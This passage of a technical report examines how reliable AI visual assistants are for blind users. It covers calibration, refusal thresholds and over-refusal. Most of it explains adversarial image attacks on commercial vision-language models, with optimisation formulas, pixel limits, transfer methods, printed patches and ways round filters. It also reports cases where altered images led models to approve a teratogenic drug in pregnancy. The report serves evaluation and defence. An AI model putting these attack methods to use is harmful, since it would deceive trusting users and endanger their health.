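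Differences between models' descriptions can also mislead users. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because it appeared in only some of the descriptions. A detail that appears in only one description may still be valuable. Only one model's description of a dragonfly photograph included the fact that the image was out of focus, a detail that a participant who posts pictures online considered very important.

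Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary of agreements and disagreements first. Most found the full list tiring, because a screen reader reads it in order and they had to remember each version. The model that writes the merged version can also make mistakes.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

One participant felt "pretty secure" about the points all the models agreed on. That confidence is justified only if the models tend to make different mistakes.

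Suppose two apps each misread the strength of a medicine 10% of the time, and there is only one plausible misreading, so they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. If *e* is each app's error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + r\,e(1-e)$$

If the errors are independent (*r* = 0), both apps are wrong 1% of the time and both are right 81% of the time. They agree on 82% of labels, and only 1.2% of those shared answers are wrong. If *r* is 0.5, both are wrong 5.5% of the time and both are right 85.5% of the time. They agree on 91% of labels, but 6% of those shared answers are wrong. If *r* is 1, the second app adds no information.

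Different models' errors are probably correlated. The models may share an encoder that loses the same fine detail, or have learned the same expectations from overlapping web data. They also receive the same photograph, so a word that is out of frame is missing for all of them. In Garg and colleagues' test, a majority vote would have identified the pack of Sprite Zero as Pepsi.

The second app may run the same model. Be My AI used GPT-4o at the time of Chen and colleagues' study, so someone who checked its answer in ChatGPT could have been asking the same model twice. Repeated runs of a single model are an especially weak check. One of Chen and colleagues' formats described a table top as "marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%)". The percentages are the shares of the models' descriptions that gave each material, but a user could easily read 56% as the chance that the table top is marble.

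Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because if two apps give different strengths for the same tablets, at least one of them is wrong. A barcode is a better second source than another VLM because it doesn't depend on a model's reading of the label. A developer who wants to use agreement as a signal can estimate *r* by running both models on photographs with known answers and counting how often they fail together.

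### Confidence scores and calibration

A system can also estimate how likely its answer is to be correct and decline to answer if the estimate is too low. One possible confidence score is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. Chen and colleagues note that closed commercial models don't provide such scores. Word probabilities are also misleading on their own, because a model may assign a very high probability to "the" as the next word even when it can't reliably identify the object.

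An alternative is to ask the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. If ten attempts produce "200 mg" six times, "two hundred milligrams" three times and "100 mg" once, the score for 200 mg is 90%. This works with closed models, but it measures only consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

Scores are calibrated if they match the actual share of correct answers, so that answers with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual test sorts answers into groups by score and compares each group's average score with its accuracy:

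$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{average score}_b\big|$$

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *n* is the total. This table shows invented results for 1,000 user questions. Some of the questions can't be answered from the photographs, and any answer to those counts as wrong.

| Confidence score | Average score | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
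| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% or more | 95% | 500 | 480 | 20 | 96% |
| 80–89% | 85% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 60–79% | 70% | 150 | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Below 60% | 45% | 150 | 45 | 105 | 30% |

The calibration error is about 5 percentage points. The scores are close to accurate in the top group and too high in all the others, by as much as 15 points in the bottom group.

To be useful, scores have to be well calibrated and also higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. This system is right 77.5% of the time overall, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer a score of 77.5%, but those scores wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to withhold.

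### Choosing a threshold

The simplest rule is to answer only when the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among the answers given, but the system then answers fewer questions and withholds more correct answers. The last two columns of the next table give the total cost if each refusal costs $1 and wrong answers cost an average of $4 or $1,000 each.

| Minimum score | Answered | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Correct answers withheld | Cost at $4 | Cost at $1,000 |
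| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 225 | 22.5% | 0 | $900 | $225,000 |
| 60% | 850 | 120 | 14.1% | 45 | $630 | $120,150 |
| 80% | 700 | 60 | 8.6% | 135 | $540 | $60,300 |
| 90% | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 295 | $580 | $20,500 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | – | 775 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

At $4 per wrong answer, the best threshold is 80%. Raising it to 90% would prevent 40 more errors but also withhold 160 correct answers. In the earlier example, a wrong medicine label costs $1,000 on average, because an unnoticed error costs $2,000 and half of the errors go unnoticed. At that cost, the system shouldn't answer and should direct the user to a barcode scan or a person.

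If *p* is the probability that an answer is correct, *K* the average cost of a wrong answer and *R* the cost of a refusal, answering is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*K* is less than *R*, which means

$$p > 1-\frac{R}{K}$$

At $4 this requires *p* to be above 75%, and at $1,000 above 99.9%.

Poor calibration leads to the wrong choice. If a wrong answer costs $3, the system should answer when *p* is above 67%. Judging by the third group's average score of 70%, the system should answer, but the group's true accuracy is only 60%. Answering those 150 questions would cost $180, and refusing them would cost $150.

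The harm caused by a refusal matters just as much. If someone is alone and needs to take a tablet tonight, being left without an answer might be as bad for them as losing $50. The required accuracy for medicine labels then falls from 99.9% to 95%, so under the formula the system should answer the top group even though 4% of those answers are wrong. It is safer to reduce the harm of refusing, for instance by connecting the user directly to a volunteer or explaining how to retake the photograph.

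Refusals also do less harm if the system withholds only the doubtful detail. "This is ibuprofen, but the strength is out of frame" gives the user more to act on than "I can't help with that." If the system refuses too often, people may switch to an app that answers everything. A refusal can also be pointless, as when VisionPal wouldn't read a participant's own mail to them.

The threshold has to be set using real users' photographs, because scores calibrated on clear pictures may be far too high on blurred ones. Testers should then measure the error rate on a separate set of photographs, since a threshold often looks better on the data used to choose it. An operator can set the minimum similarity for an image search in the same way, using searches for items that are in stock and items that aren't.

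### Models that answer questions the picture can't settle

*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025), which Hildebrandt reported on in April 2026, tested whether models decline to answer when they should. Researchers from Copenhagen and Edinburgh surveyed 106 people with visual impairments, then tested 12 open models on tasks based on the survey answers. Seven of the models also answered questions about 98 videos filmed by blind and low-vision people. Of these questions, 294 were about features such as colour, 294 were about where things were, and 294 were ones the researchers considered unanswerable from the video.

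The models scored between 56% and 78% on questions about features, but only 8% to 18% on unanswerable ones. One model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, though the video didn't show it. LLaVA-Video had the best score on features and the worst on unanswerable questions, so a test with only answerable questions would have hidden its main weakness.

These low scores probably exaggerate the problem. Some of the unanswerable questions were of the form "Is there an X in the image?" about absent objects. "No" would often be a reasonable answer, but the only answer accepted as correct was that the video didn't contain enough information.

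Karamolegkou and colleagues then told the models to respond "Not enough information" when necessary. Every model improved on the unanswerable questions, but most still scored 50% or less on them and changed little on the other questions. MiniCPM-V-2.6 and Phi-3.5-Vision improved greatly, but they also began refusing questions they could have answered. An instruction may therefore make a model refuse more often without making it better at recognising when it should. Training may work better, as it did in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments.

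Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Hildebrandt that the hardest questions "receive the most confident answers". The video test doesn't establish this, because it measured whether the models answered and not how confident they were. The models date from 2024, and those in the video test had at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a large 2026 model would perform. A developer can easily repeat the test with a current model, as long as the scoring counts "no" as correct when it is the right answer.

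### Reliability cues in commercial tools

Systems that do answer can still indicate how much to trust each answer. According to *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters* found that major commercial visual aids don't provide such cues for individual outputs or interrupt to warn of hazards. The review proposes adapting the system to the task. Dey and colleagues similarly suggest a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation questions, and spoken announcements when the system has low confidence or has failed.

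It is less clear what form the cues should take. Some of Alharbi and colleagues' participants thought confidence ratings would save time by letting them skip doubtful results, while others expected the extra information to interrupt their work. When Chen and colleagues compared ways of showing how many descriptions supported a claim, five participants preferred the names of the models, four preferred percentages, four preferred no indicator and two preferred phrases such as "well supported". Letting users choose the form seems sensible.

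A confidence cue should identify the doubtful detail in a description, and preferably the reason for the doubt, such as glare over the last digit. A single score for the whole description would be of little use, because a model may identify a bar chart with near certainty but have little basis for the highest price it reads from the chart.

Before releasing a cue, a developer should test whether it changes what people do. Some participants would hear descriptions with the cue and others without it, and all would decide whether to act on each description or check it first. The test should include plenty of correct descriptions, because a cue that makes people doubt every description would lower *u* but make the system much less useful.

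## Testing whether an altered image can change the description

Tests on users' photographs measure accidental errors, but an attacker can also cause errors deliberately by altering a picture so that a model describes a different scene while sighted people still see the original. Jia, Qin and colleagues tested this kind of attack on five commercial VLMs in August 2026 (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, 2026). The attack worked in about two-thirds of attempts, by a fairly loose definition of success.

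### How small changes to pixels add up

A digital picture stores a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, each between 0 and 255. Most of the tests below use a limit of 16/255, so no value may change by more than 16, or about 6% of the range. For example, a mid-grey pixel (128, 128, 128) can become slightly lighter, darker or tinted, but each value must stay between 112 and 144.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values. Suppose that moving any one value by a single step changes the picture's similarity to another picture by 0.0000002. Moving one value by 16 steps then has almost no effect, but moving every value by 16 steps in whichever direction raises the similarity increases it by about 0.48. Random noise of the same strength typically changes the similarity by only about 0.001, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. This is only a rough explanation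 of why a faint alteration can have a large effect, since in real encoders the effect of one change depends on the others.

To find the helpful direction, the attacker chooses a target picture that shows the scene the model should describe. A program then searches for changes that bring the altered picture's embedding close to the target's:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[1-\cos\big(E_m(x+\delta),\,E_m(x_{\text{target}})\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

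Here *x* is the original picture, δ is the list of changes, ε is the limit on them, and *E*₁ to *E*ₘ are the image encoders the attacker has. Each bracket is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction. If the search succeeds, the language model receives visual tokens that resemble the target's and fluently describes the target.

A single embedding of the whole picture leaves out much of what the language model receives, so Jia and colleagues also match parts of the pictures. They sort each picture's patches into ten groups and pull the altered picture's groups towards similar groups in the target. Without this step, the success rate in a test on 100 pairs of pictures fell from 85.5% to 69.2%.

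In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) varied the limit on how much each pixel could change in attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The average success rate rose from 4% at a limit of 4/255 to 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255.

Changes at 16/255 are faint but not always invisible. In three examples from Jia and colleagues, the reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 7 steps per value, which a careful viewer might notice as a slight texture in a clear sky. The limit is meant to keep sighted people from noticing the changes. An attacker could use stronger changes when the user is a BLV person who can't look for the texture, or when another AI system acts on the description and nobody looks at the image.

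### Full access, queries and transfer

An attacker with full access to a model can compute how every pixel affects every word. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, had this access to Show-and-Tell, a captioning model from 2015. Their method, Show-and-Fool, has no fixed pixel limit. It looks for a small change that still works:

$$\min_{\delta}\ k\cdot\text{loss}(x+\delta)+\|\delta\|_2^2$$

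The loss is low when the model gives each word of the chosen caption the highest score at its position. The second term measures the total size of the change, and *k* sets the balance between the two.

On 1,000 COCO pictures, Show-and-Fool made the captioning model produce a chosen caption 95.8% of the time. These captions came from the model's own descriptions of other pictures, so it was able to write all of them. When the target was only one to three keywords, the success rate was between 96.0% and 97.5%. The altered pictures also fooled two other captioning models.

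Two standard attacks on the image network alone succeeded only 22.4% and 34.5% of the time, but later work showed that attackers can steer captions without controlling the language model. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021) did this using only the visual model. *I See Dead People* (2023) did the same with the image encoder of a captioning model hosted by Hugging Face. The hosting service could not detect this because the attackers did the work on the encoder themselves. Any product that uses a freely available encoder without further training gives attackers the same partial access.

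An attacker with query-only access can submit pictures and read the model's answers but can't see inside the model. *Ask, Attend, Attack* (2024) presents an attack for this setting. The attack chooses a target caption, finds the regions of the picture that matter most, and changes them over many rounds, keeping the changes that bring the model's caption closer to the target. This takes many queries, so a provider has a chance to notice a long run of nearly identical pictures.

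A transfer attack leaves no such trail, because the attacker makes the altered picture with open models and submits it to the commercial model only once. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 109 seconds per picture on data-centre hardware, so computing time is not much of an obstacle.

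Altered images transfer to other models far better when they are made with several open encoders than with one. Yuan and colleagues normally used three versions of CLIP. When they used only one, success fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on Gemini 3 Flash and 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. A change that fools all three is less likely to depend on a quirk of one encoder and more likely to affect something that other encoders share.

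An encoder's family doesn't reliably predict how vulnerable a model is, so developers have to test the finished model. Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 both use SigLIP-family encoders, but the same attack succeeded 80.6% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 28.0% of the time on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

### A printed patch

All of these attacks change the image file, which sellers can do to product photographs and anyone can do to a picture they post online. But when a BLV person photographs a medicine bottle, the attacker has no access to the file and has to put something in front of the camera instead.

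Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *CAPatch*, designed a printed patch to change a captioning model's description. In their scenario, a burglar wears the patch on a jacket so that a home security system logs "A bird is flying over a body of water" instead of a man opening the door. Because the patch is plainly visible, the size of its pixel changes doesn't need to be limited. However, it has to work anywhere in the picture and despite printing, changing light and camera distortions. The researchers simulated such distortions while designing the patch and smoothed its colours.

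Volunteers then wore the printed patches in front of a video camera. With a patch that filled 5% of the picture, the system produced an unrelated caption 73.1% of the time. A second version, designed only to keep a word such as "person" out of the caption, worked 92.4% of the time.

Patches that other researchers had designed to fool image classifiers did much worse. They put "bus" into 40.4% of captions and "bird" into 32.1%, but removed words for people from only about 11%. The resulting captions included "A horse is eating a large bird in the grass."

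The three captioning systems in this study predate modern vision-language models, so the 73.1% figure is weak evidence of how often a patch would fool an app today. The threat still matters to people who photograph packages, because someone could stick a patch on one. A developer can test for this by printing patches and photographing them with ordinary phones.

### Results on commercial models in 2026

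For the August test, Jia and colleagues paired 1,000 pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks with 1,000 random COCO pictures as targets. They made the altered pictures with five open models: three versions of CLIP, a small VLM called InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. For comparison, they ran MPCAttack, which Li, Xu and colleagues had published earlier in the year in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026). Both attacks used a limit of 16/255.

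| Model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' attack | Average similarity to the target's description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% | 0.65 |
| Average | 45.2% | 66.7% | 0.54 |

With 1,000 pairs, sampling error is only about three percentage points for each model. This test was also fairer than the paper's main comparison, which averaged 75.0% across six slightly older models. The researchers had chosen some of the attack's settings by trying them on those six models, but had not used the five in the table this way.

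These figures depend on the attack as much as on the models, so a low success rate may only mean that nobody has found a better attack yet. M-Attack, a method from 2025, succeeded on GPT-5.4 between 22% and 23% of the time in all three 2026 studies that tested it. The new attacks in those studies reached 44.5% (Yuan and colleagues), 60.8% (Wang and colleagues) and 67.2% (Jia and colleagues) on the same model.

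A newer model can be more vulnerable to attack than an older one. MPCAttack succeeded 8.2% of the time on Claude 3.5 in the original paper and 68.3% of the time on Claude Opus 5 in a later study. The two studies asked for descriptions of slightly different lengths (at most 20 and 25 words), but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't help much either. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, turning on reasoning changed the attack's success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and hardly at all on Gemini 3 Flash. They suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives, so the reasoning starts from false evidence.

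Asking a second app is also a poor check. Jia and colleagues used the same pairs for every model. Of these, 75.6% worked on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, so at least 56.8% must have worked on both. In those cases the two apps would give similar false descriptions, and a user who compared them would become more confident in the wrong answer.

### What counts as success

Jia and colleagues asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture and the target picture in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success. The researchers instructed it to ignore fine details and defined scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as "Same subject but different perspectives or missing details". If the target showed a brown dog catching a frisbee on a beach, describing the altered picture as "a dog running in a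 park" would probably count as success.

The 66.7% is therefore the share of pictures for which the model named roughly the attacker's subject. It would be lower under a stricter rule. Yuan and colleagues scored their own attack at four thresholds:

| Minimum similarity | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 84.4% | 94.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 50.8% | 76.8% |
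| 0.7 | 26.8% | 32.5% | 58.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 4.0% | 12.1% |

Even a small change in the threshold can substantially change the success rate. When Wang and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, the average success rate on six commercial models fell from 75% to 57%, and at 0.7 it was 48%. If scores in the August test were spread similarly, its 66.7% success rate would be about 45% at a threshold of 0.7.

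Yuan and colleagues also checked the results without similarity scores, by extracting up to three nouns from the target's description and looking for them in the description of the altered picture. At least one noun appeared 73% of the time for GPT-5.4, 83% for Gemini 3 Flash and 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. All of the nouns appeared only 20%, 21% and 28% of the time, respectively. The figures for at least one noun are probably too high, because a common noun such as "man" could appear by chance.

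The source of the reference descriptions also matters. Li and colleagues report 88.0% success on GPT-5 when GPT-5 described the target pictures, but 24.8% on pictures from another collection, Flickr30K, where people had written the references. Because the pictures also differed, the gap can't be attributed with certainty to the references alone. But two descriptions by the same model share its vocabulary and its tendency to mention certain things, which makes a match more likely.

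Some successes may have nothing to do with the attack. In Yuan and colleagues' study, four older attacks succeeded between 9% and 16% of the time on Gemma 3, but at most 2% of the time on every other model. Perhaps Gemma 3 sometimes gives vague descriptions that fit both pictures.

The problem is probably worse for untargeted attacks, which only have to make the description wrong. On Flickr30K, one attack almost never steered Claude 3.5 towards a target, but it was still counted as successful 55% of the time at making the model's description differ from the human ones. MPCAttack's rate was 65%. Many of these descriptions might not have matched even without an attack.

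To measure an attack's effect, a tester can also run the unaltered pictures through the same procedure. If 10% of unaltered pictures count as successes and 60% of altered ones do, the attack is responsible for about 50 percentage points.

These studies also leave out much of what users need, such as a dose or an expiry date, because they ask for a description of a scene. Yuan and colleagues say that their method isn't designed for text-heavy pictures, such as screenshots, and that they haven't tested it on question answering. The results are strong evidence that an attacker can disguise the subject of a product or news photograph, but much weaker evidence that someone could change "200 mg" to "400 mg" and leave the rest of the description intact.

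### Filtering the picture first

The simplest defence is to process every picture before the model receives it, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Jia and colleagues tested six filters on 100 pairs and six commercial models. These pairs were easier to attack than the full set, so the right baseline is the 85.5% success rate in the first row, not the August results.

| Filter | What it does | Attack success |
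| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | Discards some fine detail | 80.3% |
| Reduced colour depth | Rounds each value to one of 16 levels | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | Smooths the picture but keeps strong edges | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the picture with a neural network | 61.8% |
| Median filter | Replaces each value with the middle one in a 3-by-3 square | 60.5% |
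| DISCO | Reconstructs a clean picture with a neural network | 58.7% |

The attack still worked more than half of the time against even the best filter. Reducing colour depth to 16 levels did not stop it, even though the levels are 17 steps apart and the attacker can move a value by only 16, because a change of 8 steps has nearly an even chance of pushing a value to the next level. Rounding then enlarges the change to 17.

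Yuan and colleagues tested three filters against their attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without a filter, the attack had an average success rate of 60% on 100 pairs. The rate was 61% after JPEG compression and 68% after cropping the edges and enlarging the rest to the original size. A slight blur reduced it to 18%.

Cropping probably failed because Yuan and colleagues' method randomly crops the picture many times while searching for the changes, so it favours patterns that survive cropping. Jia and colleagues similarly vary brightness and colour during their search. When they left those variations out, success fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

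A filter also changes the images that every honest user submits. A 3-by-3 median filter erases lines and dots one pixel wide, which could be parts of letters or decimal points. Blurring is risky for the same reason, and blur lowered accuracy more than any other flaw in Garg and colleagues' test. The photographs in that test were probably much blurrier than a slight filter would make them, so the filter should reduce accuracy less, but a developer would have to measure the loss.

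Another option is to add random noise, usually by making several noisy copies of the picture and taking a vote on the answers. Lee and colleagues found that moderate noise made no clear difference to GLM-5.3, but this is only weak evidence that adding noise would be harmless, because a model can answer many of the questions in that benchmark without the pictures. Voting also works better for a yes/no answer than for a descriptive paragraph, and every extra copy adds cost and waiting time.

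To decide whether a filter is worth using, let *a* be the share of pictures that someone has attacked, *s*₀ and *s*₁ the attack's success without and with the filter, and Δ*e* the rise in the error rate on ordinary pictures. The filter reduces total harm if

$$a\,(s_0-s_1)\,c_{\text{attack}} > (1-a)\,\Delta e\,c_{\text{ordinary}}$$

where the two *c*'s are the average costs of an error caused by an attack and an ordinary error. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is an attack, and DISCO adds one percentage point to the ordinary error rate. Per 1,000 pictures, it would prevent about 0.27 attacks and cause about 10 new errors. It would be worth using only if an attack did at least 37 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That could be true for a newsroom but hardly for a furniture shop.

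A less disruptive approach is to use the filter only to detect possible attacks. The system describes both the original and the filtered picture, and asks for a human check if the two descriptions name different subjects. Since the blur cut the attacks' success rate from 60% to 18%, it must have stopped at least 70% of the successful attacks from working. The corresponding minimum for the median filter in Jia and colleagues' test is only 29%. Honest users still get the answer from the unfiltered picture, though each answer takes twice as much computation. The developer also has to measure how often ordinary pictures trigger a human check.

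### Training the encoder on altered images

Filters leave the model's weakness in place. Adversarial training tries to remove it, by altering pictures during training and teaching the encoder to give them the same embeddings as the originals:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{x}\ \max_{\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\ \big\|E_{\theta}(x+\delta)-E_{\text{old}}(x)\big\|^2$$

The inner part finds the most damaging change within the limit, and the outer part adjusts the encoder's parameters θ to reduce the damage. *E*_old is the encoder before this training. Because the new embeddings are kept close to the old ones, the language model can use them without retraining.

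Robust CLIP (2024) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on adversarially altered images and used it in LLaVA. The modified model resisted targeted attacks that easily controlled the ordinary version, with each pixel changed by at most 2/255 or 4/255 of its range, but it was less accurate on unaltered pictures. Some loss is expected because an encoder that ignores small changes in pixels may also ignore small details that matter.

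Protection at 4/255 is much less than it sounds. Yuan and colleagues' transfer attack failed 96% of the time at that limit even without a defence, and the attacks on commercial models use changes four times as large. To judge protection against transfer attacks, a developer needs results at 16/255 or above. The lower limits matter mainly when the attacker has the encoder itself, as with a product built on a free one.

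Only someone who controls the encoder can use this defence. A company that builds an app on a commercial model can filter pictures and compare answers, but it has to ask the provider whether the encoder was trained this way and how much accuracy it lost as a result.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In both studies of filters, the researchers altered the pictures without accounting for the filters, then applied them. A real attacker may know or guess that an app blurs its pictures, and could then include blur in the search, as existing methods do with cropping and changes in brightness. The drop from 60% to 18% is therefore the most a developer should hope for from that blur.

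Defences for image classifiers have often failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. Sometimes a filter only makes a successful alteration harder to find, without making the model more robust. Rounding, for instance, hides how a tiny change in a pixel would affect the output, so a standard search can't find which changes to make. An attacker can avoid this problem by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation during the search.

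For a test to be convincing, the attacker must know everything about the defence, including any filter, alarm or noise, except the random numbers the system will draw. The tester should try several attacks and count a picture as safe only if all of them fail on it. If one attack fools the model on 40 of 100 pictures, another fools it on 35, and 20 of those pictures are the same, the model is safe on 45 pictures, not the 60 left by the first attack alone. The tester should also try several limits on how much the pixels can change. If an attack rarely succeeds even when it can change the picture almost without limit, it is probably faulty.

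The tester should run the pictures through the finished app, because uploading may shrink or compress them. The 2026 studies used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and it's unclear how far their results apply to phone photographs, which are thousands of pixels wide. The tester should use the kinds of photographs and questions the app handles, and choose target errors that would do harm, such as describing a recalled product as a different one.

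For these errors, an altered image should count as successful when the answer contains a specific false statement, and people should check a sample of the judge model's decisions. Testing 100 pictures is enough to reveal a serious weakness but not to measure a small improvement, because a 60% success rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

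## Judging what a manipulated answer does to people who trust the system

A model's wrong description of an altered picture misleads people only if they believe it. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that people often will, because they now ask chatbots whether a news photograph is real, a medicine is safe or a watch is worth buying. The paper calls this problem authority laundering: a falsehood that readers would doubt from a stranger comes from a system they trust.

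### How a falsehood borrows the model's credibility

Suppose someone posts a real photograph of a flood, and a reader asks Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, whether it is genuine. The reader assumes that Grok's answer is based on the picture they see. But if the person who posted it altered the pixels so that the image encoder's output resembles that of a different picture, Grok answers as if it had been given that other picture. The reader can't tell, because the photograph looks normal and the answer reads like any other. They therefore trust the answer more than a claim from the person who posted the photograph.

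The earlier attacks on commercial models support the technical part of this argument, and the rest concerns people. Most users very likely assume the model sees what they see, since few have heard of adversarial examples. It is less certain how much weight they give the answer.

Training a model to be honest doesn't remove the problem. In the notation used earlier for a VLM, with encoder *E*, projector *P*, language model *f* and question *q*, a successful alteration δ has this effect:

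$$E(x+\delta)\approx E(x_{\text{target}})\;\Rightarrow\; f\big(P(E(x+\delta)),q\big)\approx f\big(P(E(x_{\text{target}})),q\big)$$

Honesty training adjusts the model *f* so that its answers match the evidence it receives, but here the evidence is already false. A more honest model would pass on the attacker's content more faithfully. It would also have a better reputation, which the attacker wants to exploit.

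### What the attacker can't do without choosing the question

Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker with perfect control, who can show people one picture and the model another. This attacker can still only obtain answers that the model would normally give about some picture. For example, if a user asks "who died today?", a model with access to current news will not name Elon Musk, whatever picture it receives, because it will find no report of his death.

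An attacker who also writes the question can get around this. In one demonstration, an image showed a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, but an alteration made Grok process it as a portrait of Musk. When asked who it was, Grok correctly named Musk. Anyone reading the headline and the answer together would conclude that Musk had died, although Grok never stated that anyone had.

On X, an attacker can post the picture and also ask the question about it in public. In a private app, the user chooses the question, so the attacker has to rely on predictable ones, such as "is this real?" or "which should I buy?"

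### News photographs and people's identities

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used a basic attack on open CLIP models. Their limit was 8/255 in most tests, half the limit in most of the attacks described earlier. They chose suitable pictures by hand.

For the news test, they altered eight photographs of historical events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the September 11 attacks, to match the embedding of the words "fake news". They then asked six models five times whether each photograph was authentic. For the identity test, they altered a photograph of each of ten public figures to resemble each of the other nine, which made 90 pictures.

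| Model | Called the event fake (40 answers) | Named the attacker's chosen person (90 pictures) | Failed to name the real person (90 pictures) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0% | – | – |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |
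| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Eight photographs are too few to rank the models reliably. Seven of them fooled every model at least once in five attempts, so Claude's low figure doesn't mean that most of the photographs were safe. A user who asked Claude twice about the same photograph could easily have got opposite verdicts.

The news results also lack a control for the alteration itself. These files had been tampered with, and ChatGPT described the moon photograph as "altered / synthetic". In a separate demonstration, models shown an original and its altered copy could, when asked, identify the altered one by its visible noise. Some of the "fake" verdicts may therefore be reactions to the noise rather than to the planted concept. Altering the same photographs just as strongly towards an unrelated target would separate the two explanations. A reader who gets the wrong verdict is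 misled either way, but the attacker has much less control if noise is the cause.

In the identity test, it was much easier to hide who someone was than to make the model name a particular person. The last column probably overstates the attack's effect a little, because it includes any photographs the model would not have recognised anyway. The test excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they refuse to identify people.

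That refusal is not dependable. The team altered a screenshot of an article about a drug-dealing arrest so that it resembled a picture of Musk. Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Musk as the subject in all five attempts, while GPT-5.4 and Claude declined to name anyone. But with a *New York Times* article on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, GPT-5.4 and Claude named Musk every time, even though the text gave the actor's name. Of the six models, only Llama 4 Maverick answered correctly.

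Looking up the picture may not help. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump. This is a single example, but it matters for journalists, who often use image search to check a chatbot's answers independently.

Zhang and colleagues call their success rates lower bounds, because an attacker can test pictures privately and post only one that works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

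$$1-(1-s)^k$$

With a 22% success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro, an attacker would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The real gain from retrying is probably smaller, because attempts on similar pictures tend to fail together, and an attacker who needs one particular news photograph can vary only the target.

### Medicines, food and products

Roaccutane is an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects. The team altered a photograph of its box to resemble Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women, and asked models whether the product shown was safe during pregnancy. Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 each answered that it was in all five attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the medicine and gave the right warning.

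The reverse also worked. After an alteration made a box of Tylenol, a common painkiller, resemble Roaccutane, Grok warned that the drug could cause severe harm to the baby. In other examples, Grok approved a death cap mushroom disguised as an oyster mushroom and gave a recipe for a pufferfish disguised as a rockfish.

Each demonstration used a single picture, so the 25 wrong answers out of 25 about Roaccutane don't mean that the attack works on every medicine. Both medicine boxes also needed changes of up to 32/255, four times the usual limit in the study, because the models could otherwise read the packaging. Changes that large are often visible, and the attacker has to make them in an image file, such as the picture on a pharmacy's website.

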